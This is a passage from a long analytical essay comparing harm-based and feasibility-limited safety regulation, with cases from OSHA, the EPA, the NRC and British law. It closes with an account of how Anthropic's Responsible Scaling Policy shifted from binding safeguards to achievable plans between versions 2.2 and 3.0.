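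OSHA's lead rule went badly in smelting. OSHA had relied on Bergsoe's system, but the only American smelter to use it went bankrupt in the mid-1980s. The wet chemical process was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then most secondary smelters had not met even the old limit of 200 micrograms per cubic metre, let alone the new one of 50. They relied instead on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities. Workers' blood lead levels still fell markedly, partly because of these measures and partly because the EPA was removing lead from the wider environment.

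The lead standard ran into several problems at once: the price of lead collapsed after 1979, the EPA imposed its own costs on the same companies, and OSHA did not strictly enforce the engineering requirement. OSHA had demanded more than any plant had achieved for both vinyl chloride and lead, but the chemical companies could afford to respond, and better controls gave them more product to sell. The smelters were short of money and had little to gain from cleaner air except compliance. Respirators let them stay open, which removed most of the pressure to find better controls.

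### The danger that remained

In 1986 OSHA cut the limit for asbestos to 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre of air, the lowest level it thought most workplaces could achieve. It acknowledged that workers exposed at that level would still face a significant risk of cancer. *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation* (McGarity, 1994) uses the case to show that a feasibility limit does not guarantee safety. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit but told OSHA to explain why some industries could not go lower.

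OSHA made a similar admission about ethylene oxide, a gas used to sterilise hospital equipment and then suspected of causing cancer. NIOSH wanted a limit of 0.1 ppm, but in 1984 OSHA chose 1 ppm because the instruments of the day could not reliably measure much less. Within about three years, NIOSH scientists and others had demonstrated instruments that could. The Office of Technology Assessment found little sign that OSHA had asked whether better instruments were coming. Within two years of OSHA's decision, about three-quarters of hospitals had voluntarily gone well below 1 ppm, the supposed limit of feasibility, mainly because managers worried about long-term illness and future lawsuits.

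This should not happen under the statute, which requires OSHA to choose the most protective feasible limit for toxic substances. In practice, the agency tends to pick a target and then prove that industry can reach it, without having to look for the strictest target that would be feasible. The rule on grain dust, which can explode, shows how easily other pressures can influence the choice of target. OSHA began by studying a wide range of options, but after the White House budget office and, less directly, the industry objected, it studied little beyond the mild version that it finally issued. This was a safety standard, so the duty to go as low as feasible did not strictly apply. Even the mild version seems to have helped, because deaths from dust fires and explosions later fell by nearly 60 percent.

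American unions reported in 1993 that OSHA regulated cancer-causing substances to a risk of about one death per 1,000 workers, while the EPA's targets for the general public under the main pollution laws ranged from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million.

### Few rules, and old ones

Between 1971 and 1992 OSHA completed about four rules a year, most of them on accident hazards. By 1995 it had issued only about two dozen major health standards. The vinyl chloride rule was unusually fast, taking less than nine months from the first report of deaths. OSHA proposed a stricter asbestos limit in 1975 but did not adopt one until 1986. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average.

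The burden of proof explains part of the delay. For each rule, OSHA must gather facts about exposures, equipment, costs and profits in every affected industry, often from companies reluctant to supply them. Meanwhile, its budget per American worker fell by almost 30 percent after inflation between 1979 and 1994, and by the end of that period fewer than a dozen professionals staffed the office that analysed new rules. Regulators in other countries moved faster, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, because their laws required much less economic and technical analysis.

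OSHA tried once to move faster than this. In its first two years it could adopt existing limits without a full rulemaking, and in 1971 it adopted several hundred, mostly from a list a professional association had published in 1968. By the late 1980s many were out of date. In January 1989 OSHA issued a single rule that lowered 212 of the limits and added 164 new ones.

In 1992 the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals struck down OSHA's whole rule on chemical exposure limits. OSHA had analysed the chemicals largely in groups, but the court held that the agency had to show for each substance that existing exposures posed a significant risk and that the affected industries could meet the new limit. The old limits came back into force, and most of them still apply. OSHA now warns employers that many of its limits are outdated and inadequate.

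In that case, OSHA failed to prove significant risk for each chemical, as well as feasibility. Because the agency must prove both, a limit stays where it is until OSHA can justify a new one. An industry's capabilities may improve every year, but the legal limit does not tighten unless OSHA finds the time and money to prove that they have.

### Rivers and existing equipment

The Clean Water Act is a second, more encouraging example. Before 1972, federal law took a harm-based approach. States were supposed to decide how much pollution each river could take and still be safe for drinking, fishing or boating. To act against a factory, officials then had to prove that it had pushed the river over its limit. McCubbin writes that, as a result, few states adopted the standards and regulators brought very few cases.

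In 1972 Congress began to base the main limits on technology instead. Factories had to match better-than-average equipment within five years and the best available within ten, whatever the condition of the river. Officials could now enforce the limits by measuring what came out of the pipe, without having to trace the damage to its source.

McGarity credits these limits with "tremendous decreases" in industrial discharges of ordinary pollutants. Companies met nearly all of the first round of limits, and most of the second, by adding existing treatment equipment at the end of the pipe, and they seldom changed their manufacturing processes.

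A feasibility-limited rule can achieve a great deal without forcing invention if many firms lag well behind the best, because most of the benefit comes from making them catch up. Once they have, the rule can require little more until somebody improves on the best equipment.

### Is feasibility the right test?

The record has defenders and critics, and they disagree mainly about what a regulator should do with information about cost.

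Wagner argues in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards* that regulators can write rules based on available technology more easily than the alternatives, apply them more evenly and enforce them better, because regulators need to know only what current equipment can do. Wagner also argues on moral grounds that companies should do their best when other people's health is at stake. The history of the Clean Water Act fits this argument better than OSHA's does, because OSHA must also prove a significant risk and courts require proof of feasibility for each industry.

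Driesen instead considers how harms and costs are distributed. Pollution concentrates severe harm on a few people, more or less at random, who fall ill or die. The cost of controls is usually spread thinly over many people, and Driesen argues that such a cost cannot normally justify letting someone die. Widespread plant closures are different because they also concentrate serious harm on individuals. Driesen therefore thinks the law is right to limit controls only where they would cause widespread closures.

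Masur and Posner, the main critics of this view, see no good reason to treat closures as special. Losing a job is a real harm, but most people who lose one eventually find another, and an agency could weigh that harm against the illnesses a rule prevents. They also object that the test protects workers less in poor industries. For example, small foundries and ingot makers have a weaker lead limit, even though their workers tolerate lead no better than others do.

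Their preferred alternative, cost-benefit analysis, would have been vulnerable to errors in the forecasts in OSHA's files. The cost estimate for cotton dust was more than three times too high. This made no difference under the feasibility test, because OSHA found that the mills could afford even the inflated figure. Had the agency weighed costs against benefits, the same mistake could have led it to choose a weaker limit. Colburn also thinks that cost estimates are more useful in setting technology-based standards than in orthodox cost-benefit balancing, particularly when a rule may itself lead to cheaper methods. This is a good reason to distrust the precision of cost-benefit analysis, but the complaint about workers in poor industries still stands.

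McGarity makes the opposite criticism, that feasibility limits demand too little. He argues that they bring lagging firms up to standard but rarely produce new technology, so for some hazards the government should ban the substance or phase it out, and trust that someone will invent a replacement.

His best example is mirex, a pesticide that the Department of Agriculture sprayed from bombers over hundreds of southern counties to kill fire ants. Mirex caused cancer in mice, and an EPA survey found it in the body fat of a substantial proportion of people in the sprayed states. The only registered substitute was a chemical the EPA was also trying to remove from the market. Officials feared the ants would spread unchecked. Lawyers at the EPA and at an environmental group replied that no company would develop an alternative while the government gave mirex away. In 1976 the parties agreed to phase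 out mirex over two years. Well before the deadline, four companies had asked the EPA to register substitutes.

McGarity accepts that a ban will not work everywhere. It suits a problem with a single cause, and it is dangerous when failure would do great harm, which is why Congress never banned the petrol engine. Banning mirex was fairly safe because the worst outcome was more ants. Courts can also block a ban. In 1989 the EPA tried to phase out most uses of asbestos, which would have removed the danger that remained under OSHA's limit. An appeals court set the ban aside in 1991 because the agency had not first weighed the costs and benefits of milder measures.

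### Why a company might not look for a better control

A limit based on proven capability has a further weakness, which is that companies influence what regulators can prove. Suppose that the best plants in an industry emit 40 units of a pollutant and the limit is 40. One company could spend $5 million on research and find a way to reach 15, which would then cost it $2 million a year to run. If the company does nothing, it pays nothing and the limit stays at 40. If it succeeds and the regulator finds out, the limit may fall to 15, and the company will have spent $5 million to acquire a bill of $2 million a year. For the company, the return on the research is:

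gain from the discovery = savings in production + licence income − running cost − research cost

When the first two terms are small, the company does better by not looking, or by keeping quiet about what it finds. A harm-based limit of 10 would reverse this incentive, unless an escape clause excused companies that had found nothing. The company would already be over the limit at 40, and any discovery would make compliance cheaper.

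It is hard to say how often this happens, because research that a company never begins leaves no record. The clearest evidence in these cases is the car makers' patent-sharing agreement. The vinyl chloride companies showed a related problem, that an industry can also withhold unwelcome facts about a hazard. Wagner argues that technology-based standards need not freeze technology and can reward pioneers. Colburn, who surveyed the economics, is less confident. After four decades of research, economists still have no general account of when such rules lead to innovation.

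The search can still be worthwhile for several reasons. Some controls pay for themselves, as the stripping process and the new textile machines did. Fear of lawsuits can lead an organisation to do more than the law requires, as it did with the hospitals. A company that already meets a stricter standard may also want the law to require it, since the cost will fall on its rivals. In 1974 Dow urged the whole vinyl chloride industry to come down to 50 ppm, a level Dow had reached years before, but it called the limit of 1 ppm "unnecessarily stringent". Dow also had a health argument, because it had found no angiosarcoma among its own workers.

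Suppliers are the most dependable counterweight, since they profit from a strict rule and don't have to pay to run the new control. Firms that sold resin to foundries kept improving their low-formaldehyde products after OSHA's rule and later sold them abroad. Makers of hospital sterilisers began building exposure controls into their machines. But suppliers can be too hopeful, as happened at Bergsoe's smelter.

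Even suppliers need to believe that a better product will lead to a stricter rule. OSHA left its ethylene oxide limit at 1 ppm after instruments that could measure much lower levels became available.

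## What happens when nobody can meet the standard?

American law has several times required an industry to meet a standard or close, but it is hard to find a case where the government then shut down something the public could not do without. Officials usually delayed the deadline, loosened the limit or avoided applying it. Plants have closed, but mostly where something else could take their place. The firmest limits on risk, those for nuclear power, have led to shutdowns, most of them temporary.

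### Union Electric and the right to close a power station

Besides regulating cars, the Clean Air Act of 1970 made the EPA set national limits on common pollutants in outdoor air. It gave each state three years to meet the health-based limits under its own plan. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted existing polluters to meet the standard "or be closed down", according to its report, which the Eighth Circuit quoted in *Union Electric Company, Petitioner, v. Environmental Protection Agency, Respondent* (1975).

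Missouri's plan, which the EPA approved in May 1972, limited sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations around St. Louis. The local utility, Union Electric, owned three of them. It did not challenge the plan within the 30 days allowed, and it obtained temporary variances from state and county agencies. In May 1974, after two of the variances had expired, the EPA notified the company that all three plants were breaking the law.

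Union Electric went to court, arguing that it could comply only by shutting down, which would "result in an immediate cessation of civilized life as we know it". It said low-sulphur coal had become too scarce and expensive, and no reliable scrubber existed. Unreliable ones would cost more than $500 million to install and $120 million a year to run.

In June 1976 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, without deciding whether any of this was true. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that the EPA had to approve any state plan that met eight listed criteria. Feasibility was not one of them, so neither the EPA nor a reviewing court could consider it. The EPA could not object if a state wanted clean air by a certain date and was willing to force technology to get it "or lose a certain industry". Marshall added in a footnote that no plan is literally infeasible, because a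 polluter can always shut down, but courts reject that reasoning under OSHA's statute.

Marshall did not say that Union Electric had to close. The company could still argue that compliance was infeasible, mainly to the state. It could ask Missouri for another variance, which the state could submit to the EPA as a change to its plan. The governor could request a one-year postponement if the technology was unavailable and the plant was essential to national security or to public health or welfare. The EPA could also order the company to comply within a reasonable time instead of seeking penalties.

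Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the ruling but did not believe that anyone would cut off a city's electricity to enforce it. He supposed that the state or federal government would find some basis for keeping the plants open.

### What happened to the plants

In July 1976 the EPA's regional administrator told Missouri that Union Electric had been right on one point: its plants were not causing breaches of the national sulphur dioxide standards. He wrote that the EPA had no objection to a looser limit, but would have to enforce the existing one until the state changed it or put the company on a compliance schedule.

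Missouri's air commission declined to relax the limit for the whole area, but agreed to consider variances for two of the plants, Labadie and Sioux. The third, Meramec, switched to low-sulphur coal and met the sulphur dioxide limit. But the new coal made its particle filters less efficient, so the plant began to exceed the soot limits.

In January 1978 the EPA issued formal notices of violation, which exposed Union Electric to penalties of $25,000 a day. In *Union Elec. Co. v. EPA* (1978), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri blocked enforcement while the state decided whether to grant variances. He accepted testimony that scrubbers would take at least five years and cost $713 million, and he doubted that Missouri would shut down a regional power company to achieve air quality that the EPA itself considered unnecessary. Missouri granted the variances in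 July.

The Eighth Circuit overturned the judge's order in February 1979. In *Union Electric Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1979), the court noted that Labadie and Sioux still did not comply nearly seven years after the EPA had approved the plan, and held the company, the state and the EPA all partly responsible. The following month Missouri submitted revised limits for the two plants. The state's later sulphur rule, reproduced in the EPA's *10 CSR 10-6.260 Restriction of Emission of Sulfur Compounds* (2017), allowed each plant 4.8 pounds of sulphur dioxide per million British thermal units of fuel burned, compared with a general limit of 2.3 for large plants in the area.

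The most famous American ruling in favour of closing a polluter therefore ended with a looser limit. But the case is a weaker test than it looks, because the area around the plants already met the national health standards, so nobody had to choose between meeting them and keeping the city's electricity on.

The technology eventually became good enough for Sioux, where Ameren, the utility that now owns the plant, began installing scrubbers in 2006 for about $600 million. They remove more than 95 percent of the sulphur dioxide. Labadie has never had scrubbers. In 2023 it emitted more sulphur dioxide than any other American power plant, according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch's *Ameren coal plant is top polluter* (2024). Ameren plans to keep all four Labadie units running until 2042, largely because new data centers need electricity, according to Mound City Messenger's *Photos* (2026).

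The same company closed another plant, Rush Island, in 2024. A judge found in 2017 that it had modified the plant without the required permit, and in 2019 ordered it to install scrubbers there or shut down (E&E News, *Midwest coal plant closes, but its ‘pollution debt’ lives on*). The new limit would have been 0.05 pounds, about a hundredth of what Labadie may emit. Ameren (2021) told the court that it would retire the plant early instead, and the regional grid operator reviewed whether the system could manage without it. Scrubbers were known to work by then, so the industry was able to comply, but Ameren chose not to pay for it.

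A 1985 agreement, listed in the EPA's (2012) record of Missouri's plan, required the General Motors assembly plant in St. Louis to meet interim limits and then comply "by shutdown" by the end of 1987. General Motors had already opened a newer factory nearby, so it could close the old one without giving up the business.

### An ample margin of safety

Congress wrote a stricter rule for the most dangerous air pollutants. Section 112 of the 1970 act required the EPA to list any pollutant that might cause deaths or serious illness and to propose limits within 180 days. Each limit had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The section did not require the agency to consider cost or technology, and a Senate summary of the final bill said that a plant might have to close if there was no way to control its emissions. Existing plants had 90 days to comply, though the EPA could allow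 up to two years to install equipment.

For a carcinogen with no known safe dose, the EPA feared that the only limit with an ample margin of safety was zero. When it regulated asbestos in 1973, it considered banning all emissions but decided not to, partly because a ban would have stopped many important activities. Listing a chemical started a process with legal deadlines that seemed to end in closing whatever industry emitted it, so the agency had listed only eight pollutants by 1990. It had set limits for seven of them: asbestos, beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, benzene, radioactive substances and inorganic arsenic. Those limits covered only some of the sources.

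In 1976 the EPA limited vinyl chloride, a gas that had killed PVC workers, to 10 parts per million in most plant exhausts, the level it thought the best available equipment could achieve. It argued that Congress could not have meant to close a major industry when the cost would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The EPA had in effect turned a harm-based standard into a technology-based one. After environmentalists sued, the agency proposed in 1977 to tighten the limit to 5 parts per million and to aim eventually for zero. It withdrew the proposal in 1985 because no equipment had consistently done much better than the existing limit required.

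The Natural Resources Defense Council challenged the withdrawal, arguing that the EPA had to ban emissions if it could not identify a safe level. The full D.C. Circuit unanimously rejected both sides' readings in *NRDC v. EPA* in July 1987. Judge Robert Bork wrote that the agency had relied on what technology could achieve instead of judging the health risk, and had never found that the achievable level was safe. But the EPA did not have to require zero emissions either, because the Supreme Court had held in the benzene case that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

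Bork set out two steps:

1. The EPA decides what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It may not consider cost or feasibility.
2. It then adds the ample margin, to allow for what scientists do not know. Here it may consider cost and feasibility, but only in deciding how far to go below the level from the first step.

The EPA set numbers for the steps when it rewrote its benzene rules in 1989. In the first step, it would presume a risk acceptable if the most exposed person, breathing the pollutant for 70 years, had no more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing cancer from it. In the second, it would try to bring as many people as possible down to 1 in a million. If a plant's most exposed neighbour faces a risk of 3 in 10,000, the plant must normally cut that risk by two-thirds whatever it costs, and may have to stop operating if it can't. The EPA can reject any further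 cut as too expensive.

This gave section 112 a workable meaning after 17 years. Congress had lost patience with the pace, however, and rewrote the section in 1990.

### Technology first, then risk

Congress itself listed 189 pollutants, so the EPA could no longer avoid the problem by not listing them. Congress also reversed the order of Bork's steps. The EPA first had to set limits for each type of plant based on what the best performers already achieved. Eight years after setting a limit, it had to examine the residual risk and tighten the limit if the public still lacked an ample margin of safety.

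The first stage produced nearly a hundred standards in about fifteen years, whereas officials had regulated seven pollutants in the previous twenty. They could write the new standards without deciding how many cancers were acceptable, and no industry had to fear a limit of zero.

The second stage was slower and less strict than it first appeared, and the EPA missed many of its deadlines. If the remaining cancer risk is above 1 in a million, the EPA must consider a tighter standard, but the D.C. Circuit held in 2008 that the agency need not reduce the risk to that level. The agency can still find a risk unacceptable, in which case it can't take cost into account. It made that finding in 2024 for chemical plants that emit ethylene oxide, where it estimated that the most exposed neighbours faced a risk far above 1 in 10,000.

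A clause from 1970, still in force, also lets the president exempt a plant for two years at a time if the technology to comply is not available and the exemption serves national security. In March 2025 Ameren Missouri (2025) requested an exemption for its Labadie and Sioux plants to delay a tighter limit on toxic particles. It argued that monitors could not reliably measure emissions at the new level, that no supplier was likely to guarantee equipment to meet it, and that its customers included military facilities. But Ameren also named the equipment Labadie would need and said installing it would take too long. Much of its argument was therefore about time and cost, which the clause does not mention.

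President Trump granted the exemption within weeks. St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren asks for coal plant air pollution reprieve from Trump* (2025) reports that the administration had invited power companies to apply by email, and that the president called the new standards commercially unviable in his proclamation. Later that year he also exempted many of the chemical plants covered by the 2024 rule. Congress had set two demanding conditions for an exemption, but it let the president judge whether a plant met them.

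### Does an unattainable rule go unenforced?

The history of section 112 supports a common argument against harm-based rules. In *The Pathology of Symbolic Legislation* (1990), the law professor John Dwyer argued that legislators take credit for promising safety at any cost and leave an agency to deal with the consequences. He argued that the agency then resists, and the public gets less protection than a modest law would have provided.

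The argument is right about what happened but needs some qualification. The EPA mostly avoided writing limits under section 112, which is different from failing to enforce them. It could avoid writing them because the section required no limits until the agency listed a pollutant. The car limits would take effect unless someone intervened, and the industry eventually met two of the three. Some rules that look attainable also go unenforced, as OSHA's engineering requirement for lead smelters largely did.

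In American food law, the Delaney Clause of 1958 barred food additives that cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats and was then the only artificial sweetener on the American market. Consumers protested, and within the year Congress suspended the ban and required a warning label instead. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit held that a similar clause for dyes left no exception for trivial risks, even for Orange No. 17, whose estimated lifetime cancer risk was 1 in 19 billion. The dye was taken off the market. Both clauses were equally absolute, and the evidence for banning the dye was much weaker, but few people cared about losing it.

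### Nuclear plants and adequate protection

American nuclear law has maintained a workable absolute requirement. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure that every reactor provides "adequate protection" to public health and safety. In August 1987, a week after the vinyl chloride ruling, the D.C. Circuit held in a case brought by the Union of Concerned Scientists that the NRC could not consider cost in deciding what adequate protection requires. The NRC may consider cost only when it orders improvements beyond that level.

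The NRC has closed working reactors on these grounds. In March 1979 it ordered five to shut down because engineers had used a faulty computer program to calculate whether the reactors' pipes would survive an earthquake. The reactors restarted after their owners redid the calculations and strengthened pipes where necessary. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

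These orders were easier to give than an order to close Union Electric would have been, because other power stations could replace the lost electricity and the owners knew how to fix the problem. The NRC has also never defined adequate protection numerically. It presumes that a plant that complies with its regulations is safe enough, so it can adjust the required level of safety by judgment, and cost may influence that judgment even when the law forbids it.

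This seems to have happened at Davis-Besse in Ohio. In 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor's lid and drafted an order to shut the reactor down for inspection by the end of the year, but they let the owner wait until February 2002. Inspectors found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the steel, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay in large part to save the owner money, but the NRC's chairman rejected that conclusion.

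### Britain's ceiling and the duty beneath it

British law limits an employer's safety duty to what is feasible, but it can also require an activity to stop. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect workers and the public "so far as is reasonably practicable". The phrase has a settled meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed when the side of an underground road collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time or trouble involved is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The employer has to prove that it is.

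In symbols, an employer may refuse a precaution only if:

cost > disproportion factor × value of the harm prevented

The factor is greater than one, and regulators expect it to rise with the risk. The British test compares cost with benefit, which OSHA's does not. It makes no allowance for a struggling employer's lack of money, and it lets even a rich employer refuse a precaution that achieves very little.

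On its own, the "reasonably practicable" test could permit a very dangerous activity if every further precaution cost far too much. The British regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, therefore added a ceiling. It normally treats a risk of death above about 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable whatever the benefits. Below the ceiling, employers must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. Below about 1 in a million a year, the regulator does not usually ask for more. It developed this approach for nuclear power stations in the late 1980s and extended it to other hazards in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001).

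Suppose a factory has 100 workers, each facing a 1 in 2,000 chance of being killed in a given year. A new guard would halve the risk and last 20 years. It would prevent half a death on average, worth £1 million if the regulator values a life at £2 million. With a factor of 3, the factory must buy the guard unless it costs more than three times that, or £3 million. If each worker instead faced a risk of 1 in 500, the factory would have to get the risk below 1 in 1,000, whatever the cost, or stop the work.

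The ceiling is not absolute. It appears in guidance, not in the act, and the regulator allows activities above it for exceptional reasons. It also seldom restricts British industries, because most are well below it. That is probably one reason it has lasted, because a regulator can credibly threaten to stop the few activities above a limit when nearly everyone else already meets it.

### Five responses

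The outcomes in these cases, and in the earlier ones on cars and workplaces, fall into five groups.

| Response | Examples | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | Rush Island; Orange No. 17; five reactors in 1979 | The required protection, without the plant or product |
| Delay with interim limits | Car limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Partial protection at once and the full standard years later |
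| Reinterpretation | The EPA's 1976 vinyl chloride rule | What existing equipment could achieve |
| Non-enforcement | Most toxic air pollutants before 1990; lead smelters | Little from the rule itself |
| Repeal or relaxation | Labadie's sulphur limit; the 1970 nitrogen oxide target; the saccharin ban | A permanently weaker requirement, or none |

The cases are few and mostly famous, so any explanation of the pattern is tentative. How much people would miss the activity seems to matter most. It explains the different outcomes for saccharin and the dye better than the size of the risk does, and also why Rush Island could close in 2024 when Union Electric's plants could not in 1976. The number of firms that fail at once also matters. A government can shut one plant and let competitors supply its customers, but it has never been willing to shut down a whole essential industry.

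When closure is not an option, which of the other responses follows depends largely on how the law is designed. If the statute allows a temporary delay with interim limits, officials tend to use it, and the original target may survive. Section 112 gave the EPA few options between closing an industry and leaving it alone, so the agency reinterpreted the law or did nothing. Inaction is also easier when a rule takes effect only if officials act. If a limit applies automatically, anyone who wants to relax it must at least do so in public.

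Whoever wrote a rule can relax it most easily. Missouri could loosen its own sulphur limit with the EPA's consent, whereas car makers had to persuade Congress to loosen the limits they faced. A company that sets its own rule needs nobody's consent to change it. Anthropic, for example, dropped its commitment to pause AI development by revising its own policy.

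## How did Anthropic's policy move from required safeguards to achievable ones?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026 it replaced most of that promise with plans it believed it could carry out. Anthropic has published each version and explained its reasons, so this is the best-documented case of a developer moving from one kind of standard towards the other. The company doesn't call its policy technology-forcing or feasibility-limited, so either label is an interpretation.

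### A threshold, a safeguard and a stop

Early versions of the policy paired capability thresholds with AI Safety Levels, numbered sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. Each level included a deployment standard to guard against misuse and a security standard to guard against theft of the model's weights. Level 2 applied to ordinary models until they could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, at which point Level 3 applied.

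Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, the procedure was as follows:

1. Anthropic fully tested any model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested.
2. Its staff had to make a positive case that the model was well below every threshold. If they couldn't, the company treated the model as having crossed one.
3. Anthropic then had to show that it met level 3 before it deployed the model.
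4. If it could not meet level 3 at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
5. If those failed too, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training on any model at least as capable until its security reached level 3.

The highest threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic estimated how fast "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better methods, had grown each year from 2018 to 2024:

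4.2 (more computing power) × 2.8 (more efficient algorithms) × 3 (improvements after training) ≈ 35

Two years of such growth in one year would be a 35 × 35 increase, or roughly a thousandfold. If Anthropic observed or projected that pace, it would need at least level 4 security, which was meant to stop thieves working for a state. The company never finished defining level 4. It promised to do so before it trained or deployed a model that needed it.

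### How far the early policy forced technology

Two features of Anthropic's policy resemble technology forcing. Anthropic based the required protection on the harm to be prevented, regardless of what its rivals did, and it promised to stop if it fell short of that protection. In 2024 it also replaced lists of specific controls with the results those controls had to achieve, so its engineers could choose the method.

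When it announced the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described the policy as an internal "forcing function" and credited it with better classifiers, which are filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company put level 3 into effect in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, and some other developers later adopted similar filters against biological weapons. This is the company's own account, and nobody can say how much of the work it would have done without the policy.

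Other features fit the feasibility model better. Anthropic wrote in version 2.2 that it believed its required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", and that it had weighed the risks and benefits of developing advanced models. That is close to Judge Wright's test of technological feasibility for OSHA.

Anthropic also judged its own compliance. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. After the first year, Anthropic disclosed several small lapses, including a round of tests that finished three days late. It responded to the delay by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six.

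In May 2025, the same month it put level 3 into effect, Anthropic narrowed the level 3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning people with regular access to the systems that handle the weights. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model added little to it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to accept it before the change took effect.

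### What version 3.0 changed

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, whatever rivals do | Carry out the company's plans and recommend stricter safeguards for the whole industry |
| Safeguards already in place | Level 3 | Level 3 or better |
| Safeguards for more capable models | Level 4 or higher, still to be defined | A list of company projects |
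| If safeguards fall behind | Equivalent interim measures, then withdrawal of the model or a pause in training | A required delay only in certain situations involving competitors |
| Goals for new safeguards | Requirements | Public goals that do not bind the company |
| Public reporting | Summaries when a model is released | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| Outside scrutiny | Expert advice and a yearly check on procedure | The yearly check, plus published reviews of some Risk Reports |
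| Who can change the policy | The board, after consulting a trust | The same |

The central change was to separate what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives both a company plan and a more ambitious industry recommendation for each capability threshold. One threshold covers AI that could help a well-funded team create weapons far deadlier than past pandemics. The recommendation is that even such a team should be unlikely to get past the filters or steal the model. Anthropic itself plans to apply its level 3 protections to more uses of the model and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats early.

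The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is wider for AI that automates research. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. The argument should also cover malicious insiders, up to the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and monitor its critical development work, test its models' behaviour systematically and improve its search for weaknesses in its filters. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

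Anthropic kept the harm-based level of safeguards as a recommendation, but now required of itself only what it expected to achieve alone. The exception was the protections it had already achieved, which it promised to maintain or improve regardless of what others did.

Anthropic moved its targets for new safeguards into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it calls "ambitious but achievable". It grades its own progress and may change the goals, although it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it could not meet it. The only penalty for falling short is damage to its reputation. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an account of the new policy by the research organisation GovAI, notes Anthropic's statement that falling short would "reflect poorly" on the company.

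In its Risk Reports, Anthropic must also estimate the residual risk from its models, say whether it is meeting its own recommendations for the industry, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals pose anyway, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on its policy.

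Outside experts must review a report if it covers models that could automate or dramatically speed up top-level research and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic, see a nearly complete version and publish their opinion, which can embarrass the company but can't stop it. The National Academy of Sciences had more power under the Clean Air Act of 1970, because its findings could block a suspension of the limits on car emissions.

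Version 3.0 also changed what Anthropic has to prove before it can go ahead. Under version 2.2, stopping was the default, and the company needed a reason to continue. A footnote provided an exception under which Anthropic might lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

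Under version 3.0, continuing is the default. Anthropic must delay a model capable of automating research in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, and it can't yet make a strong case that it has contained the risk.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, and it has not yet matched their safeguards.

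Evidence of either kind is hard to get because companies keep their plans and much of their security secret. A third commitment resembles a best-available-technology rule. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the rewrite. One was that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

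Another was politics. The company had hoped that governments would act once models reached dangerous levels, and it found that they had moved slowly.

Anthropic's remaining reason was that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement. It cited the research institute RAND, whose 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers each is meant to stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers, level 3 criminal groups, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and level 5 those agencies' top-priority operations. According to Anthropic, RAND called level 5 "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from the national security community.

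In version 3.0, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with RAND's level 4, even for AI that automates research. RAND's judgement about level 5 therefore doesn't show that these safeguards are unachievable, although the highest levels of the old policy might eventually have required level 5.

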